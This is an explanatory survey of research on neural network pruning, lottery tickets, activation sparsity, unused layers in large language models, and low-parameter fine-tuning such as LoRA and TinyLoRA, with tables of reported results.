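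Frankle and colleagues suspected that the problem was the random order in which a network sees its examples during training. To test this, they trained two copies of a network on the same data in different orders, then mixed their final weights in various proportions. If the mixtures work as well as the two copies, the order made little difference to where training ended up. They call such a network stable.

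Two copies of LeNet ended up in the same region even when they were trained separately from the start. For the larger networks, some mixtures of the two copies' weights were no better than guessing. But when Frankle and colleagues trained a single network for a while before copying it, the copies ended up in the same region. This took 3% of the training for ResNet-20 and 20% for ResNet-50.

The solution, called rewinding, was to reset the weights to their values from an early training step instead of their random starting values. Pruned versions of ResNet-50 reached full accuracy when rewound to about 5% of the way through training, close to when they became stable. In the other networks too, very sparse subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. This is a correlation across a few image classifiers, but it held when a lower learning rate made a network stable from the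 start.

Rewinding weakens the original hypothesis because, in the larger networks, it finds a subnetwork that can finish training alone after the full network has started training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that winning tickets exist broadly but that finding them before training is impractical. The evidence that they exist broadly is stronger for small networks than for ResNet-50, where resetting the weights to their initial random values gave almost no advantage.

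How much the choice of connections matters also depends on sparsity. Frankle and colleagues could delete a random 83% of VGG-16's weights and still reach full accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they deleted more, only iterative magnitude pruning worked, and even that failed with less than 1.2% of the weights left. For the much smaller ResNet-20, random deletion stopped working after only 20% of the weights were removed, and iterative magnitude pruning stopped working with 13.4% left.

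### Are the inherited values worth anything?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They took networks that others had pruned, reset the remaining weights to new random values and trained them again. When pruning had removed whole channels (groups of weights that produce one output of a layer), the retrained networks usually did as well as the fine-tuned ones or better. VGG-11 with half its channels removed reached 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from random values, it reached 70.0% when trained for as many passes through the data as the full network, and 71.2% when trained for longer.

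Removing half of a network's channels leaves a narrower network, so channel pruning mainly chooses a good width for each layer. Liu and colleagues therefore describe it as a form of architecture search. For some VGG networks, choosing widths this way gave the same accuracy as narrowing every layer uniformly, with only a fifth as many weights. In newer residual networks, uniform narrowing often did just as well.

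The results were different when individual weights were removed. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, pruned networks trained from fresh values mostly matched fine-tuned ones, though some fell short at high sparsity. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning but only 74.9% when trained from fresh values, even with extra training.

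Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets directly on CIFAR-10, using a single round of pruning and two learning rates:

| Network and sparsity | Learning rate | Original starting values | Fresh random values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.01 | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.01 | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.1 | 93.2% | 93.1% |

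Starting from the original values helps at the low learning rate but makes almost no difference at the high one, which is standard for these networks and gives better results. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the trained weights closer to their starting values. The stability experiments are consistent with this, since lowering the learning rate made the outcome depend less on the order of the data.

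Frankle and Carbin replied that fresh starting values work in VGG-19 until about 80% of its weights are removed, after which the original values matter. Liu and colleagues found that fresh values still worked with 95% of the convolutional weights removed. After a longer training run, their network reached 93.6% accuracy, about the same as the unpruned network. Frankle and Carbin's smallest VGG-19 tickets have even more of their weights removed, 98.5%, so both sets of results can be right.

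*A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer pruning methods, which adjust the weights while choosing which ones to delete, outperform retraining from fresh values.

### The same test on language models

*Small LLMs*, which shares two authors with Liu and colleagues' study, repeated the comparison in 2026. The researchers trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They compared the result with models of the same reduced design that started from random values and trained on either 50 billion or all 250 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests:

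| What pruning removed | Pruned and retrained | Random start, 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Part of each layer's width (Minitron) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward neurons (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Individual weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

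With 50 billion training tokens each, the pruned models did far better than models trained from random weights. When both had 250 billion tokens in total, starting from random weights worked better for models with whole layers removed, but slightly worse for models with individual weights removed. *Small LLMs* concludes that fine-grained pruning passes on knowledge that extra training can't fully replace. But models pruned with FLAP, which removes large components, also stayed ahead, so the size of the removed parts can't fully explain the results.

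The remaining advantages are small. Each average is uncertain by about 0.4 points, based on the standard errors of the eight tests, and the researchers trained each model only once. In the Wanda comparison, the lead was 6.5 points over the shorter run from a random start but 0.9 points over the longer one, so training longer from a random start achieved most of the benefit of starting large.

The full model also takes more computation to train per token, so equal token counts don't mean equal computation. By the study's figures, training the model with half the layers from a random start on 250 billion tokens takes about 40% less computation than the whole pruning procedure, and it produced a better model. Pruning still makes sense for someone who already has the large model.

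### Good networks inside random ones

Some subnetworks perform well with weights that were never trained. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) fixed every weight at its random starting value and gave each one a score. Their method uses only a set percentage of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. A weight's score rises when including that weight would push the next neuron's input in a direction that lowers the loss, so an excluded weight can return later.

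Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork of a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights that matched the ImageNet accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 and had fewer weights. The best such subnetworks that Zhou and colleagues had found earlier reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset.

Ramanujan and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why wide networks should contain good subnetworks. If each subnetwork has probability q of being good enough, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a billion and there are ten billion subnetworks, that chance is about 0.005%, and it shrinks further in wider networks because the number of subnetworks grows extremely fast with width. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. In 2020 Malach and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large random network will typically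 contain a subnetwork that closely approximates a given target network.

*Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection a few fixed random values and trains the network by selecting one of them, instead of by choosing whether to keep or delete the connection. LeNet classified 97.0% of handwritten digits correctly with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. A six-layer network with eight values per connection did better on CIFAR-10 than the same network trained in the usual way.

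All of these networks were learned, but gradient descent used the training data to choose among random values instead of adjusting them. The unused values contribute nothing to the final network, but without them the method would have had too few to choose from.

### Letting the connections change

Evci and colleagues' method, RigL, never trains a full network. It starts with randomly chosen connections and, every 100 steps, deletes some of the smallest weights in each layer. It then adds the same number of new connections where a small change would lower the loss fastest. New weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't immediately change the output. RigL replaces 30% of the connections at first and gradually fewer later.

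With 90% of its weights set to zero, ResNet-50 reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with RigL, compared with 65.8% when its connections were fixed. Training with RigL for five times as long raised accuracy to 75.7%, 1.1 points below the full network, and took about half the computation of training the full network once. A smaller network without zeros also improved with five times the training, but only to 71.3%.

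In a small language model that predicted text one character at a time, pruning still gave a lower loss than RigL. The sparse networks RigL finds are also not winning tickets, so a sparse network can work well even if it could not have learned alone from its starting weights.

### What the spare weights do during training

Frankle and Carbin's explanation is that a larger network has more chances of starting with weights that can be trained. For example, a network might have to return a positive number x unchanged by adding up the outputs of ReLU neurons that each multiply x by one weight. A neuron whose weight starts out negative always outputs zero. Small changes to the weight don't affect that output, so gradient descent leaves the weight where it is. A neuron that starts with a positive weight can learn the task. Training therefore fails half the time with one neuron, but only about once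 in a thousand tries with ten, because all ten would have to start out negative. After training, a single neuron with a weight of 1 is enough to do the task.

The experiment with fresh random values supports this account in small networks, as do the good subnetworks found inside random ones. But Frankle and Carbin present it as an untested conjecture. It explains less in ResNet-50, where the original starting values gave little advantage. Liu and colleagues' experiments also count against it, because their high learning rates nearly eliminated the benefit of favorable starting values.

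Another explanation is that extra weights give training a way around regions of high loss. Evci and colleagues looked for a low-loss path from a ResNet-50 trained with fixed sparse connections to a better one produced by pruning. Every line and curve they tried within the sparse connections crossed a region of high loss, but when they allowed all the connections of the full network, they found a path along which the loss fell almost steadily. They tried only simple curves, so a low-loss path within the sparse connections might still exist. More training with fixed connections didn't get the first network out of its poor solution, but RigL, which changes the connections during training, did.

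Theory gives this account some support. Du and colleagues proved that training a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network reaches the lowest possible loss, although a theorem about very wide networks doesn't determine how many spare weights a practical one needs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites a related result that if a narrow network can express the target function, a typical larger network that has learned the training data will generalize well. So a small solution can be a reason to expect good results from a large network, even if training the small one directly fails.

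Extra weights can also make learning faster. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) found that wider and deeper transformers converged in fewer steps and less time, and lost less accuracy when compressed. It therefore recommends training a large model and compressing it heavily when training compute is limited, but leaves open why large models learn faster. The results of *Small LLMs* fit this explanation best, since five times as much training made up most or all of the difference.

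RigL replaces some of a sparse network's connections during training, which separates the number of weights the network needs at once from the number of connections it needs to try. In a training run of normal length, the 90% sparse ResNet-50 goes through about 250 rounds of replacements, totaling some 37 times the number of connections it holds at any moment. Many of these replacements must bring back connections already tried, because the full network has only ten times as many connections as the sparse one. A network with the same number of weights but no replacements is six points less accurate. A weight that can be deleted from a finished network without losing accuracy may therefore have been necessary for finding the others, and a pruning percentage reflects only the weights needed to run the network.

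## Are neurons and layers of large language models left idle?

Researchers can also look for unused capacity without deleting anything. They run a model on ordinary text and record which neurons are active and how much each layer adds.

### Neurons that never fire

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for unused feed-forward neurons in the OPT models, the family from which SparseGPT could remove half the weights. These neurons use ReLU, so each one is either active or outputs exactly zero. They tested the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents, code and mathematics. In some layers of the model with 66 billion weights, over 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they output zero on every token.

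The dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their live neurons were active less often. Many of the live neurons in these layers responded to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers process simple patterns, few enough that a large model can have a separate neuron for many of them. They suggest that later layers process meanings, which far outnumber the neurons.

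A neuron that is inactive throughout a test may still respond to something rare. A neuron active on one token in 100 million would probably output only zeros on 20 million test tokens, but it would have been active about 1,800 times during OPT's 180 billion tokens of training. Checking the weights can settle some cases. In a language model with ReLU, *Stochastic activations* (2025) found many neurons whose incoming weights were less than a thousandth of the average size. The input to such a neuron is close to zero whatever the text, so these neurons are unused.

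### Few exact zeros in current models

Most current models no longer use ReLU. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most common design for the feed-forward layer and lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that have it. SwiGLU calculates two numbers for each neuron, u and g, from two separate weight matrices. The neuron's output is

u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU gives −0.27 when g is −1 and −0.03 when g is −5, so a strongly negative g nearly switches the neuron off, but the output is almost never exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) measured both kinds of neuron in a single model. About 86% of the outputs were zero in the squared-ReLU part, compared with roughly one in 85 million in the SwiGLU part. Counting dead neurons the way Voita and colleagues did would find almost none in a SwiGLU layer, even if most of its outputs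 were too small to matter.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measured how many small outputs a model can do without. For each token, they kept the largest outputs in a layer until these made up a chosen share of the total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. If the outputs are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the chosen share is 90%, the rule keeps 6 and 3 and removes the other three. They then looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine tests, mostly multiple-choice:

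| Model family | 1B to 1.5B | 3B to 4B | 7B to 12B | 27B to 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 50% | 59% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 44% | 50% | 52% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 50% | 71% | 61% | 66% |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs only about a quarter of its feed-forward neurons for a given token, and the instruction-tuned version needs about 16%. Szatkowski and colleagues regard the share of neurons that can be removed as a lower bound, because a rule adapted to each layer might remove more. In *Partial Gating*'s ordinary SwiGLU model, removing the smallest half of the outputs raised perplexity only from 13.97 to 14.02, and removing 80% raised it to 14.96.

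The share that can be removed also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked text over several passes, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove 83% of the outputs on one common-sense test but only 51% on another.

The rule chooses neurons afresh for every token, so this doesn't show that three quarters of them could be deleted. If each token used a random 30% of the neurons, ten tokens would together use about 97%. Real choices overlap more, but a neuron that is idle for one token may be essential for the next, as with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

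### Superposition

A network may even depend on its neurons being idle most of the time. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as each feature is rarely present. (A feature is some property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a school.)

Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

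- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two outputs by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1. The checks for B and C give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so all three answers are correct. If A and B are both present, the checks for A and B each give 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, two of the three appear together on only about 0.03% of inputs.

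When only A is present, the second neuron outputs zero. Deleting it would do no harm on those inputs, but it would make B and C indistinguishable, since both would become −0.5. A neuron's output of zero on one input is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't need it.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that large-scale superposition in transformers is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a network could have low activity and still be using all its capacity. Superposition can't explain neurons with near-zero incoming weights, because they don't respond to any input.

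### Removing whole layers

Because of residual connections, a transformer's final vector for a token is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added. If a layer adds a vector one twentieth as long as the running sum, it can change the sum's direction by at most about three degrees.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used these angles to decide which layers to remove:

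1. Choose how many consecutive layers to remove.
2. For every block of that length, measure the angle between the vector that enters the block and the vector that leaves it, averaged over many texts.
3. Remove the block with the smallest angle and connect the layers on either side.
4. Repair the damage with a small amount of further training, on 164 or 328 million tokens.

The blocks with the smallest angles were mostly in the second half of the network, but never at the very end. Gromov and colleagues tested the shortened models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy stayed fairly steady at first, then dropped to the level of guessing after they removed 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first Qwen models. Simply removing the deepest layers, except the last, worked almost as well after the repair.

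Llama-2-70B's loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, even where MMLU accuracy hardly changed, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of the model does nothing. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed.

Mathematics might suffer more because its answers are longer. If removing layers caused a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens, a 100-token answer would fail 63% of the time. Gromov and colleagues tested this explanation by having the shortened models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed steady over a wide range of layers removed, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the damage, especially since HellaSwag needs no long answer either. Gromov and colleagues think the deeper layers matter less for storing knowledge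 than for reasoning. That fits these results, but a few benchmarks can't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning.

### Do later layers compute anything new?

Csordás and colleagues studied the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. The size of each layer's contribution, relative to the vector it is added to, drops sharply around the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. When they skipped one layer at a time, the contributions of later layers changed a lot if the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but little if it was in the second half.

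Yet the layers in the second half mattered about as much as the others for predicting the next token. They seem to make separate corrections to the prediction instead of building on each other's results. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer only for earlier tokens, predictions for the tokens that followed barely changed.

The transformer's design partly explains why late layers have little effect on future tokens. A token's vector can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above, and fewer layers remain near the top. Skipping the last layer for earlier tokens can't affect the calculations for later ones. A small effect on future tokens is therefore weak evidence that a late layer is wasted, since predicting the current token is also useful work.

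Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems make more use of the later layers. Their depth score averages the positions of the layers, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. However, each level of difficulty had only 20 examples. Small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the transformer architecture doesn't prevent a model from varying the number of layers it uses.

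In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors at each layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights from those at each layer of one with 1.5 billion. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, for example halfway through both networks. They conclude that the larger, deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. But even the best predictions can be poor, and whatever the maps couldn't predict may include computation that only the larger model does.

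### Effective depth in Qwen2.5

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, quantified these ideas in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They compared base models, instruction-tuned models and versions that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

Hu and colleagues measure residual similarity, the cosine of the angle between what a layer adds and the vector it adds to. It is negative when the layer removes some of what is already in that vector and positive when the layer strengthens it. The values are mostly negative in the middle of the network and turn positive later. They take the layer where the sign changes as the model's effective depth.

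Their other method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. They measure how far this early prediction is from the final one using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Effective depth is then the layer where the divergence falls below half its maximum. The table shows the results on GSM8K, as a percentage of all layers:

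| Model size | Layers | Similarity: base | Similarity: instruction-tuned | Similarity: R1-distilled | Logit lens: base | Logit lens: instruction-tuned | Logit lens: R1-distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 82% | 82% | 7% |
| 7B | 28 | 43% | 75% | 61% | 86% | 93% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 65% | 69% | 65% | 85% | 88% | 83% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 73% | 67% | 91% | 92% | 88% |

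Larger models have more effective layers, but the percentage of layers that are effective changes little with size. Reasoning models don't use more of their depth than non-reasoning models, so Hu and colleagues attribute their better performance to longer written reasoning. Task difficulty also made little difference to effective depth. The instruction-tuned 32B model's effective depth, measured by residual similarity, was 69% on HellaSwag, 73% on GSM8K and 69% on the AIME competition problems.

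The choice of measure makes more difference than any of these factors. The 32B models use about 70% of their layers by residual similarity and about 90% by the logit lens. A layer that strengthens the existing vector may also be doing useful work, so the point where the similarity turns positive doesn't necessarily mark the end of useful computation. Hu and colleagues used a third measure, the first layer where the five most likely tokens in the early prediction overlap with the final five by more than 30%. This layer came 86 to 96% of the way through the network, which suggests that the last third does some useful work.

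The 7% figure for the smallest distilled model means that its effective depth was one layer on GSM8K, compared with 20 on HellaSwag. This gap is more likely a failure of the measure than a real difference, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

### The curse of depth

Deeper layers may contribute less because of where the network applies layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current models apply it to the input of each attention and feed-forward layer. Early in training, each layer therefore adds a vector of about the same length to a running total that grows with each layer.

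*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple calculation. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up on average, so the total after L layers has a length of about √L. After four layers the total has length 2, and the next vector is half as long. After 64 layers the total has length 8, and the next vector is only an eighth as long. Training could offset this by enlarging later layers' weights, but most models use weight decay, which keeps weights small.

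Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the growth can be much faster than this. In their analysis, the variance of the vector grows at a rate between linear and exponential in the number of layers. If the growth is exponential, very deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. The proof assumes that weights and vectors are independent and normally distributed, which training doesn't guarantee.

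The experiments are more convincing. In Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-13B and DeepSeek-7B, many of the layers beyond about the 18th could be removed individually with little effect on MMLU accuracy. In BERT-Large, an older model that applies normalization after each layer, late layers instead mattered more than early ones. Sun and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained two models of 130 million weights that differed only in where they applied normalization. Each test removed only one layer, so the results don't show how many could be removed together.

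Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's position, so the sixteenth layer's input is divided by 4. This slows the growth of the vector and adds no weights. In their tests, it improved training for models with 130 million to 7 billion weights, and they report that a model could reach the same loss with 66% fewer weights. Those runs used only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per weight for the largest model.

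LayerNorm Scaling helped much less with more training. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million weights on 200 billion tokens and models with 1.7 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one. It also did not make the later layers more useful by the measures tested. The depth score fell, and the model reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than the standard model did.

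Kapl and colleagues had more success with networks that grow during training. Their method, LIDAS, starts with a few layers and repeatedly copies four from the middle, and the copies' weights then change independently. On one reasoning task, the standard model with 1.7 billion weights reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown model kept improving up to its last layer. Growing the network also made training 29% faster.

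Using more of its depth did not lower the grown model's loss, which was 1.96 for both models, but it did improve reasoning. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 18.6% on mathematical word problems and from 34.8% to 47.3% on a set of artificial reasoning tasks. After further training on mathematical text, the grown model's lead shrank to 1.3 points on the word problems but was still about 10 points on the artificial tasks.

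Much deeper networks run into a limit that these fixes don't remove. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained transformers with up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and depth. Models with standard normalization stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling began to do worse beyond 96 layers. *LayerRoPE*'s own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping what the layers add, had the lowest loss at every depth. So some of the apparent waste in deep models may come from their design, not from the extra layers having nothing useful to learn.

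### Spreading activity more evenly

If a few neurons account for most of the activity, training might bring the others into use. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous Parameter EXpansion Training Makes Better Large Language Models*, found that activity was spread more evenly in Mistral-7B than in the weaker LLaMA-7B, and in Llama-3.2-3B than in the weaker Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B. Two pairs are little evidence, and the models in each pair also differ in their training.

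More active weights are more important to the model's performance. LLaMA-2-7B solved 12.0% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. Disabling the least active 10% of its weights left this unchanged, disabling a random 10% reduced it to 11.5%, and disabling the most active 10% reduced it to zero.

The training method of Gu and colleagues, called APEX, divides training into stages. At the start of each stage, it identifies the attention heads and feed-forward neurons that most often rank among the most active, and those that most often rank among the least active. It then replaces the weights of the least active group, W_N, with

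W_N + W_P M

where W_P holds the weights of the most active group and M is a matrix that training adjusts. M starts at zero, so the model's behaviour doesn't change at first. As M changes, the less active units take on mixtures of the weights of the more active ones. At the end of the stage, APEX stores the sum as ordinary weights, so the model doesn't grow.

Fine-tuning 52% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights with APEX gave an average score of 44.0 on six tests, compared with 43.1 for fine-tuning all the weights. Adjusting only the most active units, without the mixing step, gave 42.9. Gu and colleagues also continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. APEX reached a perplexity of 5.75 after 3 billion tokens, while ordinary training reached 5.83 after 10 billion. That is 70% fewer tokens, but the figure overstates the benefit because ordinary training had already reached 5.87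 after 3 billion tokens and improved little after that. After 10 billion tokens, APEX reached 5.44, and its average accuracy on ten tests was 53.1%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary training.

Activity became more even in the models trained with APEX, but that alone doesn't seem to explain their better scores. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with a direct penalty on uneven activity, its average score fell from 34.4 to 29.7. Fine-tuning with APEX, using the same number of trainable weights, raised it to 42.6.

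## How much of a language model has to change to learn a new task?

APEX fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B by adjusting about half of its weights. Other researchers have improved language models by training far fewer parameters, in one case only 13.

A change to a network can be small because few numbers have to be trained, or because few weights change. Intrinsic dimension counts the numbers that have to be trained, while update sparsity is the share of weights that keep their values. Adding the same number to every weight of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes all the weights but requires training only that number. Changing only the diagonal of the matrix leaves 99.9% of the weights as they were, yet the change can have the full rank of 1,000.

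### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how few numbers a network has to adjust in order to learn. They wrote its weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ is the list of all D weights and θ₀ holds their random starting values. The list v contains d trainable numbers, all zero at first, and P is a table of fixed random numbers with D rows and d columns. Training changes only v, and each number in v moves all the weights at once, in proportions that P fixes. Li and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger d. They took the intrinsic dimension to be the smallest d that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

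A network with three weights shows why this can work. Suppose the settings that solve the task form a line in three-dimensional space. If d is 1, the weights can only move along a random line through their starting point, and that line will almost certainly miss the line of solutions. If d is 2, they can move anywhere on a random plane, which will almost certainly cross the line of solutions. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 2, the number of weights (3) minus the dimension of the set of solutions (1).

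Li and colleagues give a larger example with 1,000 weights, in which the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, so from any solution the weights can move in 990 independent directions without breaking them. As expected, training in a random subspace first succeeded when the subspace had 10 dimensions (d = 10).

The intrinsic dimension of a real network has to be measured by experiment. A handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750, or 0.4% of its weights. LeNet's was about 290, out of 44,426 weights. Anyone with the random seeds that generate the initial weights θ₀ and the projection matrix P can rebuild the larger network from 750 numbers, which take up about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 for the full set of weights.

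However, the rebuilt network still has 199,210 weights and uses them all to classify a digit. It is also not very good, since 90% of the original performance is low for this task. Li and colleagues chose that threshold because the dimension needed for full performance varied widely and was sometimes almost as large as the number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the estimate depends on the training method as well as the threshold. In its experiments, pruned and retrained networks often reached a low loss with fewer trainable numbers than random subspaces needed. This is plausible because pruning uses the trained network to decide which weights to keep, while P is random.

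Li and colleagues also measured 20 digit classifiers of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every extra weight added a dimension to the set of solutions rather than another value that training had to get right. They suggest that this makes large networks easier to train, because solutions fill more of the space of possible weights.

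### Starting from a pretrained model

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the random starting weights with those of a pretrained language model. They tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa on two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000 examples. The table shows how many trainable numbers each model needed to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance:

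| Model | MRPC | QQP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These models have hundreds of millions of weights, and with d at 1,000, the table P for RoBERTa-Large would fill 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used a fast transform that has the same effect without storing the table. They also set aside one trainable number per layer to scale that layer's change, which usually reduced the total number needed.

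The 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds because it includes the accuracy a model would get by guessing. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task, the target is 76.5%. Guessing already gives 50%, so a model can meet the target with about three quarters of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives over guessing.

Larger pretrained models generally needed fewer trainable numbers, both in the table and in a comparison of over a dozen models on MRPC. The models differed in training as well as size, because training one design at many sizes would have cost too much. Li and colleagues had found almost no effect of size, but their networks started from random weights. A larger pretrained model has usually learned more before fine-tuning begins, so it may have less left to learn.

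### Low-rank adaptation

Random subspaces are hard to train in when models are large. The usual method for training few numbers is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is m by n, B is m by r and A is r by n, so training adjusts r(m + n) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. The product BA can change every weight in W, but the change has a rank of at most 8.

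LoRA has a minimum size because, even at rank 1, it trains one parameter for every row and every column of each weight matrix it adapts. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts that minimum at about 3 million parameters for Llama-3-8B and introduces TinyLoRA, a method that can train as few as one.

### Thirteen trained numbers

TinyLoRA uses the directions in which a matrix already has its strongest effect. Every matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where V contains input directions, U contains the matching output directions, and Σ contains the singular values. TinyLoRA keeps only the r largest singular values and their directions, and changes the matrix to

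W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random r-by-r matrix, and training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. In the main experiments r is 2, so Vᵀ reduces an input to two numbers. The matrix in the brackets mixes them, and UΣ turns the result into a change in the output.

Different weight matrices can share the same v. If they all share a single number, raising it from 0 to 0.1 changes every matrix at once, each in its own fixed way. Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes in the 16-bit format that Morris and colleagues used, but before rounding, they change nearly every weight in the matrices to which TinyLoRA applies.

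Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions:

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
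| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

With reinforcement learning, a single trained number raised accuracy by about four points. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million.

### Two untrained scores

A table in the same paper gives a different starting score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. The untrained model is listed at 88.2% and the version with 13 trained numbers at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. According to the caption, Morris and colleagues took the scores for untrained and fully trained models from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025).

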